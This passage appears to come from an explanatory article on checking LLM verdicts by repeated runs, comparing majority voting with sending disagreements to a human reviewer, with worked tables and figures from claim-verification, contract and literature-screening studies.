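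The narrow view left out evidence for some correct claims, so the system rejected them. About 94 percent of the claims it kept were right, but it kept only 71 percent of the right claims it had found. The narrow check rejected 594 claims that an earlier step had confirmed after reading the whole page, and 391 of them were right. The evidence was often elsewhere on the page, for example in a "Trusted by" heading above a row of hospital logos. These figures rely on an answer key that one model drafted, another re-checked, and a person only partly reviewed.

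A contract has the same problem when a definition or exception is in another clause. A model that sees only the liability clause may give the same wrong verdict every time because it misses an amendment 80 pages later. To limit such errors, one step in Duran and colleagues' system reads the whole page whenever the quotation doesn't name both the hospital and the product. In a smaller test on 266 pages, the system with this step kept 81 percent of correct claims, up from 36 percent, and 93 percent of the claims it kept were correct, up from 89 percent. A contract system could split its questions in the same way but include the definitions and amendments in every request.

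### Sending disagreements to a person

An organization can require all runs to agree, rather than just a majority, and send any case where they differ to a person. The table compares the two approaches for three independent runs with two possible verdicts.

| Chance that a run is right | Single run wrong | Majority of three wrong | All three agree on the wrong verdict | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
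| 90% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 27% |
| 70% | 30% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 63% |
| 30% | 70% | 78.4% | 34.3% | 63% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Referral catches many of the errors that a majority vote would miss, including most of those on items where the model is usually wrong. It catches none in the last row, because the model makes the same error in every run and no disagreement prompts a review.

The next table applies the rule to Zhang and colleagues' published counts for 93 contracts. An item goes to a person unless all twelve answers agreed, and the person is assumed to always reach the right verdict.

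| Model | Accuracy of a single answer | Items sent to a person | Wrong verdicts accepted | Accuracy after referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 75% | 9 | 17 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | 16 | 11 | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80% | 21 | 8 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85% | 17 | 6 | 94% |

The gains are much larger than those from voting, because a person supplies information that the model's own answers lack. Jev, the most consistent model, benefited least. It sent the fewest items for review and had the largest number of wrong verdicts among the items it didn't send. In practice, an organization would make fewer than twelve runs and so would miss some unstable items.

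In Figalová and colleagues' study, the two screening passes disagreed on 94 of 1,131 abstracts. The lead reviewer needed about a minute per abstract, so checking those 94 would take a little over an hour and a half, compared with almost 20 hours for the whole set. If the reviewer kept every eligible paper among them, the review would find 276 of the 316 eligible papers, up from 261 with the first pass alone. It would still miss the 40 that both passes rejected.

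A person who reads everything independently catches more missed papers than a second pass does. The first pass missed 55 eligible papers, of which the second pass kept 15 and the lead reviewer kept 46. The comparison favors the reviewer because the reviewer's choices helped determine which papers anyone read in full, but the gap is large. A different reader is a better check than another run for errors that a model repeats.

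Agreement may also be weaker evidence of correctness in models that reason before they answer. Althoubi compared the same models with reasoning on and off, using almost 75,000 answers. In all ten comparisons, two independent wrong answers were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. A reasoning model can therefore make fewer mistakes overall, but comparing its repeated answers can miss a larger share of them.

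Vote shares can help decide which items a person should review first. Duran and colleagues combined them with other recorded signals into a confidence score. With 94 percent of the kept claims correct, the score kept about 77 percent of all correct claims, compared with 63 percent for the fixed voting rule on the same data. But when they required 99 percent of the kept claims to be correct, only 12 of the 6,428 candidates qualified, so no threshold let the system accept many claims with almost no errors.

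Deterministic serving makes repeated runs identical, which removes the disagreements that referral depends on. Suzuki proposes varying the configuration deliberately, for example by using another type of GPU. An organization could record the verdict from one fixed configuration and use runs with a different document order or a different model to choose which items a person checks. If those extra runs are also deterministic, an auditor can later reproduce the disagreement that led to the check.
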